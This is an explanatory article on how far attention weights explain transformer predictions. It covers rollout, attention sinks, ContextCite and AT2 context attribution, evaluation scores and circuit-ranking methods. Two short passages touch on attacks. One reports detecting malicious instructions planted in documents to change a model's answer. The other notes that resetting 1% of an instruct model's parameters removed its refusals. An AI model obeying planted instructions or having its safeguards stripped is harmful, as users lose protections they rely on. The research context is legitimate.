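Like raw attention weights, rollout has no sign, so it doesn't separate evidence for a prediction from evidence against it. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes that rollout estimates contributions to the classification token regardless of which class scores highest.

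Biccari and colleagues identify another problem, which comes from the multiplication itself. They measure how much the rows of a table differ by taking the largest total variation distance between any two rows. In the example, this distance is 0.6 for layer 1, 0.3 for layer 2 and 0.18 for the rollout, which is the product of the first two. When the distance is small, every position appears to draw on the same tokens in the same proportions. In their transformers, which predict a person's age from metabolic measurements, the rows became more alike with depth.

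Repeated averaging alone can produce such convergence, so it isn't evidence that the model has learned which inputs matter. Across all the variables, rollout rankings agreed only weakly with rankings from approximate Shapley values, though some of the top-ranked variables matched. Biccari and colleagues use rollout to describe how attention spreads across inputs, and they state that they don't treat it as a faithful attribution.

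Attention flow has a stronger mathematical basis. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky proved that attention flows are Shapley values, whereas raw attention weights cannot be. However, these Shapley values divide flow through the attention tables, not the model's output, among the tokens. *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers* (Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke, 2025) makes the same point about Shapley values built from attention, which describe the model only as well as the simplified game they are computed from does.

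### Attention sinks

In language models that generate text, much of the attention weight goes to the first token, whatever it is. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. The name comes from *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023), which studied models that save memory by storing only the most recent tokens. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) recounts that these models worked until they dropped the first few tokens from storage, when their prediction error rose sharply. Keeping the first four tokens restored performance, but keeping only one or two did not fully restore it.

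Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, counted a head as having a sink if its average weight on the first token was above 0.3. The table shows the percentage of heads that met this standard:

| Model | Ordinary text | Random tokens | One token repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 77.00 | 70.29 | 62.28 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 92.47 | 90.13 | 0.00 |
| Mistral-7B | 97.49 | 75.21 | 0.00 |
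| LLaMA3-8B | 99.02 | 91.23 | 0.00 |

Most heads still have an attention sink at the first token when the text is meaningless, so that token's content can't be the main reason for its weight. When the text is one token repeated, all positions in the last three models have identical hidden states, so the first can't be distinguished from the rest. GPT-2 adds a different vector at each position, so its repeated tokens remain distinguishable.

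Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, used a stricter threshold of 0.8. The share of heads whose average attention to the first token exceeded it was 45.97% in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, 73.49% in the 70-billion version and 78.29% in the 405-billion version. The last figure implies that at least 63% of the largest model's attention went to the first token on average. Barbero and colleagues put this share at almost 80% for a typical prompt.

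Attention sinks make rollout nearly useless in decoders. Suppose that in each of 12 layers, every later position puts 0.6 of its weight on the first token. Rollout averages the weights with the identity matrix, which reduces this to 0.3. The first position can attend only to itself, so any share that reaches it stays there. The share left for all other tokens is therefore multiplied by 0.7 at each layer, and after 12 layers rollout assigns 98.6% to the first token. Abnar and Zuidema developed their methods on encoders without this restriction, and warned that decoders would need a correction for their bias towards early tokens.

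### What a sink is for

The softmax forces a head's weights to sum to 1, even when no earlier token is relevant. The first token could then absorb the weight, as BERT's separator tokens seem to do. Gu and colleagues found that the first token's value vectors were much shorter than average in LLaMA3-8B, so attention to it adds relatively little to a head's output.

Gu and colleagues also tested the idea by training small models in which every head had an extra learned key with a value fixed at zero. In these models, 73.34% of heads developed a sink on the extra key, and none developed one on the first token. The models predicted text as well as models without the extra key, although this sink could not pass on any information. When they instead gave the extra key a long fixed value vector, the sink moved back to the first token.

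In another experiment, the researchers replaced the softmax with separate sigmoid functions, so that the weights no longer had to sum to 1. In models with a billion parameters, the share of heads with a sink fell from 45.11% to 2.46%, while the loss rose only from 3.07 to 3.10. Together, these experiments are strong evidence that many sinks exist because the softmax forces the weights to sum to 1.

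Barbero and colleagues argue that heads so often do nothing because too much mixing over many layers would make the hidden states too similar, and that sinks slow this mixing. Their bound on how strongly one token can affect another multiplies attention weights along each path through the layers, much as rollout does. Weight on the first token makes the other paths weaker. In training runs that differed only in context length, sinks were almost absent with 128-token contexts and much more common with longer ones.

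They also replaced "greatest" with "best" in a prompt for Gemma 7B. The change spread much further through the hidden states when they removed the beginning-of-sequence token. This test is less convincing, because removing the token may disrupt the whole model. In one of their small models, trained with a fixed token at the start, removing that token raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. The trend across the three Llama models fits their account, but Gu and colleagues found clearly stronger sinks in larger models for only one of five model families.

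Because the loss rises so much, leave-one-out would probably also rank the beginning-of-sequence token as very important. Attention and leave-one-out would then agree, but their agreement would not show which words of the text led to the prediction.

Work from 2026 has concentrated on why the first position becomes the sink. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) starts with how attention averages values. Averaging tends to reduce variance, but the first position can attend only to itself, so its output has higher variance. A few feed-forward neurons then greatly amplify the difference. Li and colleagues created sinks at arbitrary positions, either by changing which tokens a position could attend to or by increasing the variance of its hidden state.

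A more recent account, *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (2026), also focuses on values that have not been mixed with others. RoPE is how most current models encode position. When the beginning-of-sequence token was moved to position 16, a sink formed there too. When the input was a single repeated token, none of the five models tested had a sink at the first position. Inserting one different token produced sinks in 68% to 80% of heads in Llama-2-7B and 42% to 55% in Qwen2-7B, but almost none in Pythia-1B. The different token matters because later positions differ from the first only when they average different values. The result for Pythia suggests that unmixed values do not always produce a sink.

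Some sinks may carry information. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) distinguishes heads that use a sink to do nothing from heads that use it to broadcast shared information to many positions. Both produce the same bright stripe in a heatmap, so telling them apart requires examining the values and the resulting updates. That analysis concerns image models, but *BOS Summary* (2026) cites similar evidence that sinks in models of images and text encode global information. Gu and colleagues' zero-value experiment shows that language models can work with an empty sink, but it doesn't rule out that some sinks carry information.

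### What a raw heatmap can show

A row of weights still accurately describes the proportions in which one head combined the values at one layer. Over many texts, these weights can reveal what a head responds to. In a first-layer head of Gemma 7B, Barbero and colleagues found that a position puts its weight on the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise on the beginning-of-sequence token. The apostrophe has the longest value vector and the beginning-of-sequence token the shortest, which supports the reading that this head responds to apostrophes. Clark and colleagues found BERT heads that follow particular grammatical relations.

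An attention weight near zero is often easier to interpret than a large one. It means that the head passed on almost nothing directly from that position, unless the value vector there is unusually long. The word may still be important, because the same information could have arrived through another head, an earlier layer or the residual connection.

Averages over heads and layers need more care. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (Dangal and Shakya, 2026) measured how attention falls with distance. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, tokens exactly 100 positions back seemed to get 3.7 times as much attention as tokens five positions back, because the sampled position was sometimes the first token, which is the attention sink.

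Dangal and Shakya also increased the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation in every head. Average attention to these tokens rose by 16% to 24%, but the predictions of GPT-2 and LLaMA-3.2-1B showed no clear change. The test was fairly weak, since the average weight in LLaMA-3.2-1B rose only from 0.0112 to 0.0139, and they confirmed the rise only at a distance of five tokens. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that average attention measures a word's influence.

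Raw heatmaps are least defensible when they shade the input words by their attention weights in a late layer. By then, the vector at each word's position depends on many words, and the token with the darkest shading may have contributed almost nothing. First-layer weights avoid most of this mixing, which may be why they matched the effects of replacing words so well in Abnar and Zuidema's small model, but they describe only the first of many steps in the computation.

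## Attention as a source of attributions in large language models

People often give a language model documents and a question, then want to know which passage led to a particular statement in the answer. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) call this task context attribution in *ContextCite*. For a given statement, it assigns a score to each source, usually a sentence from the documents.

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues distinguish sources that cause a model to write a statement from sources that support the statement. If a model misreads a sentence and writes something false, the misread sentence caused the claim even though no sentence supports it. Ordinary citations are meant to show support, whereas the goal of context attribution is to find causes.

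Explaining a generated statement differs from explaining a class label in several ways. A classifier chooses from a fixed set of labels, but a statement is a sequence of tokens, and its probability is the product of each token's probability given everything before it. The scores therefore explain the statement's exact wording and treat the earlier part of the answer as given. If the model takes a figure from a document in its first sentence and later repeats it, erasing the document may hardly affect the probability of the repetition. The model may also have learned the fact in training, in which case no source should get a high score.

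### Erasing random sets of sentences

ContextCite is a method based on erasure. Let v_i be 1 if source i stays in the prompt and 0 if it is missing, and let f(v) be the probability of the original statement given the remaining sources. The method has three steps:

1. Remove a random set of sources, each with a probability of one half, and run the model to get f(v).
2. Repeat this 32 to 256 times.
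3. Fit a linear formula to the results: log(f(v) / (1 − f(v))) ≈ b + Σ_i w_i v_i

The weight w_i is the attribution score of source i. LIME explains classifiers in much the same way.

One of the paper's examples is an answer about the weather in Antarctica, based on 98 sentences. Leave-one-out would need a run for each sentence, but ContextCite used only 32 runs. Normally, 32 results could not determine 98 weights, so the fit includes a penalty on the total size of the weights (the lasso), which sets most of them to zero. This works because a statement usually depends on only a few sources. Two sentences were mainly responsible for the Antarctica answer, and the effect of removing both was about equal to the sum of the effects of removing each one alone.

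Random erasure also reveals duplicated evidence that leave-one-out misses. For the earlier classifier that needs only one of "superb" and "moving", fitting the formula to all four combinations, without the penalty, gives each word a weight of 1.47. However, the classifier that needs both words gets the same weights, so these weights, like Shapley values, don't distinguish the two classifiers.

With only 32 erasures, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, gradients, text similarity and attention on three datasets. The attention method, which averaged the weights over all heads and layers, came close to ContextCite on Llama-3-8B but did poorly on Phi-3-mini.

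Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues also planted malicious instructions in the documents to change the model's answer. ContextCite ranked the planted text first more than 95% of the time. As with planted shortcuts, the correct attribution is known, but text that determines the whole response is probably easy to find.

### Learning which heads to trust

ContextCite has to repeat its erasures for every new answer. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) introduced AT2, a method that uses erasures to learn which attention heads are informative, so that later attributions need no erasures.

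Averaging treats all heads alike, although they attend to different things. In one example, Phi-3.5-mini's output gives the lengths of a football kicker's field goals as 27, 21 and 25 yards. One head in layer 19 attends to those three numbers in the input article, while heads in layers 6 and 25 attend to seemingly unrelated words. In a similar example from *RCStat* (2025), the best head in a layer picks out the correct number, but the average over heads also includes several irrelevant tokens.

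AT2 gives each head h in layer ℓ a coefficient θ_ℓh and scores source i as

τ_i = Σ_ℓ Σ_h θ_ℓh a_ℓh(i)

Here a_ℓh(i) is the attention that the head pays to the source, summed over the source's tokens and averaged over the tokens of the statement. Suppose that a model has only two heads, and that erasure has shown head A to be much more informative than head B:

| Source | Attention, head A | Attention, head B | Average of the two | Score with coefficients 1.0 and 0.1 |
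|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.61 |
| Second | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Third | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.11 |

The average ranks the second source first, and the learned coefficients rank the first source first.

Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 heads, with one coefficient for each. Training starts with equal coefficients, which is the same as averaging, and adjusts them until the summed scores correlate as well as possible with the effects of random erasures. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry used 2,000 examples with 32 erasures each, or about 64,000 forward passes. ContextCite would need the same number to attribute 2,000 answers with 32 erasures each. After training, each attribution takes AT2 less than half the time of one forward pass, including the time to recompute the attention weights, which fast implementations of attention don't store.

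AT2 consistently did better than averaged attention and gradients, and about as well as ContextCite did when it used many erasures. This was true even for Phi-3.5-mini, where averaging attention did poorly. Coefficients learned from a general collection of instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task itself, which is good evidence that some attention heads have similar roles across many texts. The method also worked on a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, where the sources included the model's own written reasoning.

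Learned coefficients can also be negative, which partly makes up for attention weights never being negative. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) describes experiments on GPT-2 small in which a false claim in the prompt competes with a fact the model learned in training. Several heads raise the logit of the false answer and two heads lower it, but all of them attend mainly to the same token, so a heatmap cannot distinguish the two groups. AT2 could give them opposite signs, but each head keeps the same coefficient for every text.

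Gradients can be used to correct attention weights differently for each text. In BERT classifiers, Eggen and colleagues multiply each attention weight by the gradient of the predicted label's logit, discard negative gradients, and average over heads. This method needs no training on erasures, but it requires a backward pass for every text and loses the evidence against the label.

Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry describe two other limits of AT2. It adds up the effects of separate sources, so it misses interactions between them. Attention also relates to the whole distribution over next tokens, not just the token the model writes. If "cat" has a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, the model probably attends to evidence for both, so some of its attention when it writes "cat" goes to evidence for "dog".

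### Averaged attention, learned weights and erasure in numbers

Researchers usually evaluate attributions with the linear datamodeling score (LDS). They remove random sets of sources, add up the attribution scores of those that remain, and compute the rank correlation between these sums and the statement's actual probabilities. Another measure, the top-k drop, is how much the statement's log-probability falls when the k highest-scoring sources are removed.

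Kang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model*, report both measures for an approach much like AT2. The sources are regions of an image, and the statements are steps in a model's written reasoning. The table shows averages over five kinds of task, with times for the first model:

| Method | LDS, Qwen3-VL-8B | Top-5 drop, Qwen3-VL-8B | LDS, GLM-4.1V-9B | Top-5 drop, GLM-4.1V-9B | Seconds per ten tokens |
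|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.31 | 0.12 | 0.010 |
| Averaged attention | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.020 |
| Input gradients | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.84 | 2.80 |
| Learned head weights | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.98 | 0.024 |

It may seem odd that random scores reach an LDS of 0.31. If each source stays with a probability of one half and the effects of sources add up, the ordinary correlation between predicted and actual effects equals the cosine between the scores w and the true effects e:

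Σ_i w_i e_i / (‖w‖ ‖e‖)

Suppose that three sources have true effects of 3, 1 and 0. Giving each a score of 1 yields a correlation of 0.73, even though equal scores don't show which source matters. They only count how many sources are left, and the statement is usually more probable when more remain. This also raises the correlation for random positive scores and for attention weights, which are never negative. Averaged attention is therefore much closer to useless than its correlation of 0.40 suggests.

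The LDS is also biased toward learned head weights, because training maximizes almost the same correlation. The top-5 drop is better evidence because training doesn't optimize it directly. It is more than three times as large with learned weights as with averaged attention. An existing method based on the models' internal activations did nearly as well, with a top-5 drop of 0.99 on the first model, but took 1.90 seconds per ten tokens.

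For text, *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) reports an LDS for ContextCite on LLaMA 3 8B of 0.83 on MS MARCO and 0.89 on Natural Questions, two question-answering datasets. *AttriBoT* (2024), a set of shortcuts for approximating leave-one-out, scored 0.82 and 0.86 in the same test. One of these shortcuts runs the erasures on a smaller model, which makes the results somewhat less faithful to the larger one. The scores for text are not comparable with those for images, and the 2026 paper warns that both the LDS and the top-k drop favour methods based on leave-one-out.

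Other erasure methods can also outperform ContextCite. One comparison in *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025) removed the three segments each method ranked highest and measured the drop in the average log-likelihood of Qwen2.5-7B's response. The drop was 0.802 for ContextCite, 0.879 for a Shapley-based method, and 0.917 for the paper's own method, which chooses its erasures adaptively. Removing random segments lowered it by 0.107.

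### Prompts with a known source

All these scores treat the effect of erasure as the ground truth. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* (Sun, Atanasova and colleagues, 2025) instead uses prompts where the answer reveals which source the model used. For example, a model that has learned that the football club Newport County is based in Newport is given a passage placing the club's headquarters in Ankara. If the model answers "Ankara", it must have used the passage, and if it answers "Newport", it probably relied on memory. Other prompts contain an irrelevant passage that mentions another city, or two passages with different false answers.

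Sun and colleagues tested five models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on four datasets. They compared leave-one-out, integrated gradients and two methods that each display the attention weights of a single head. The ordinary attention method uses the last-layer head whose output points most strongly towards the answer. Their own method, MechLight, searches every layer for the head that most raises the answer's logit relative to that of a rival answer.

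They then measured how much the five highest scores in a passage reduced uncertainty about which source the model had used. With one conflicting passage, leave-one-out typically removed 19.8% of the uncertainty and MechLight 16.5%, while ordinary attention and integrated gradients removed only about 9%. When the task was to tell which of two passages the model had used, MechLight removed 24.9% and leave-one-out 17.9%.

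These figures probably understate what a reader could learn, because the measure uses the five scores but not the words they belong to, and a reader who saw "Ankara" highlighted would know more. MechLight also has an advantage because it uses the rival answer, which is rarely known in practice. It picks a head that promotes the passage's answer when the model used the passage, and one that promotes the remembered answer when the model used memory. Some of the difference between its heatmaps therefore comes from the selection rule. Still, the gap between the two attention methods supports the idea behind AT2 that the choice of head matters a great deal.

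All four methods became less accurate in longer contexts. When there were two long passages, leave-one-out and integrated gradients tended to favour the later one, while both attention methods favoured the earlier one. Swapping the passages did not remove these biases. A highlight in the first of several retrieved documents may therefore reflect the document's position more than its influence.

### Moving attention to see whether behaviour follows

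AT2 uses attention weights without changing them. In July 2026, Dangal and Shakya published experiments that change the weights. They increased attention to function words and punctuation by adding a constant δ of up to 2 to these tokens' scores before the softmax, in every head and layer. They found no clear effect on GPT-2 or LLaMA-3.2-1B.

The results for two other models were less uniform. On OPT-1.3B, the change reduced "degradation" by up to 2.82 percentage points at short distances and increased it by up to 1.53 points at longer ones, for a net effect near zero. On LLaMA-3.2-3B, it increased degradation by up to 5.03 points, but this result rests on only two random seeds. Dangal and Shakya use "degradation" both for attention fading with distance and for worsening predictions. Their description of the experiment doesn't specify which they measured, so it is unclear whether the figures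 describe the models' behaviour.

The shift is also puzzlingly small. Adding 2 to a score multiplies its exponential by 7.4, yet average attention to the chosen tokens rose by only 16% to 24%. In a single head, the rise would be this small only if those tokens already had about four fifths of the attention.

A second experiment tested whether attention predicts retrieval. Each prompt stated four facts about people with invented names, and the model had to rank the right name above the other three. At a distance of 80 tokens, OPT-1.3B succeeded in 84.0% of trials and LLaMA-3.2-1B in 58.5%. Attention had faded less in OPT (by 82%) than in LLaMA (by 90%), so this difference is what attention would predict, although Dangal and Shakya argue the opposite. The results at 10 tokens support their conclusion better, because both models did much worse there (36.0% and 35.5%) even though attention is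 stronger. However, the spacing between the facts changed along with the distance, so these results aren't conclusive.

The study doesn't count against AT2, which relies on the differences between heads that a uniform shift ignores.

### Where a head looks and what it moves

Researchers who study circuits, the sets of internal components that produce a behaviour, usually judge an attention head by its output. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, September 2026) ranks attention heads, feed-forward units and the connections between components by how much each is needed to preserve an answer.

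The method gives each component H a learned score s_H. Each training step picks a random budget k and keeps a share α_H = σ(s_H + c) of the component's own activity, where σ is the sigmoid function and the constant c makes the shares add up to k. The rest is replaced with the component's activity on a second text that has a different answer. With scores of 2, 0 and −2 and a budget of 1.5, c is 0 and the shares are 0.88, 0.50 and 0.12. Training adjusts the scores so that the model keeps its original answer. Because the budget changes at every step, the scores give a single ranking that works for circuits of any size.

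On the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, the version that ranks connections scored 5.6, while the runner-up scored 1.95. The benchmark measures how strongly a circuit favors the right answer over a rival, scaled so that the full model scores 1, and averages this over circuits of different sizes. A score of 5.6 therefore means that the selected circuits favor the right answer far more strongly than the full model does, presumably because they leave out parts that oppose it. The ranking is evidently very good at finding components that promote an answer, but the score doesn't measure how closely the circuits match the model. Arora and colleagues recognize this problem and add a measure based on how often the circuit still favors the right answer, on which their method also does well.

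Another experiment ranked changes to the model's parameters. Resetting 1% of the parameters of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to their values before instruction training removed the model's refusals but preserved its other capabilities. Neither experiment shows which words of a prompt led to a statement, but the benchmark result shows how to find the heads that matter for an answer without reading their attention weights.

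The attribution graphs that Anthropic introduced in 2025 trace how features, which are interpretable directions in the hidden states, affect one another and the output. To make these effects additive, the method fixes every attention weight at its value for the given prompt. The graph can then show what information a head moved from one position to another, but not why the head attended to the first position.

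Keeping the attention weights fixed can even reverse a token's apparent role. In the three-token example from the beginning, subtracting the first token's contribution with the weights fixed lowers the probability of the positive label from 0.744 to 0.676, so the token seems to support the label. Deleting the token instead raises the probability to 0.900, which suggests that the token counts against the label.

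Later work at Anthropic tries to explain the attention pattern too. Queries and keys are computed from hidden states that can be written as sums of features, so the score between two positions is a sum over pairs of features, one from each position. For example, a head might attend to a name because a feature for "a surname comes next" at the current position matches a feature for "surname" at the earlier one. This explains a score before the softmax. The final weight also depends on the scores of all the other positions, so a complete explanation has to cover why the head did not attend to them.

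### Calibrated attention as a predictor

AT2 is best regarded as a way to predict the effects of erasure with little compute. When its predictions are accurate, it identifies the sources whose removal would make the statement less likely, as ContextCite does. This is one useful kind of explanation, but the evidence for it comes from the erasures used to train and test AT2, so any distortion they cause carries over.

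A head's large coefficient does not show that the model relied on that head. A head's attention can predict erasure effects well because it attends to the same words as other heads that affect the model's prediction, even if its own output has no effect. Testing whether the model relied on a head would require changing that head's output, as circuit research does.

The prediction may be enough for someone checking an answer to decide where to look. Removing the two or three highest-ranked sentences and running the model again takes far less compute than 32 random erasures, and it measures the sentences' effect instead of predicting it. Removing them together as well as separately is useful in case they state the same fact.
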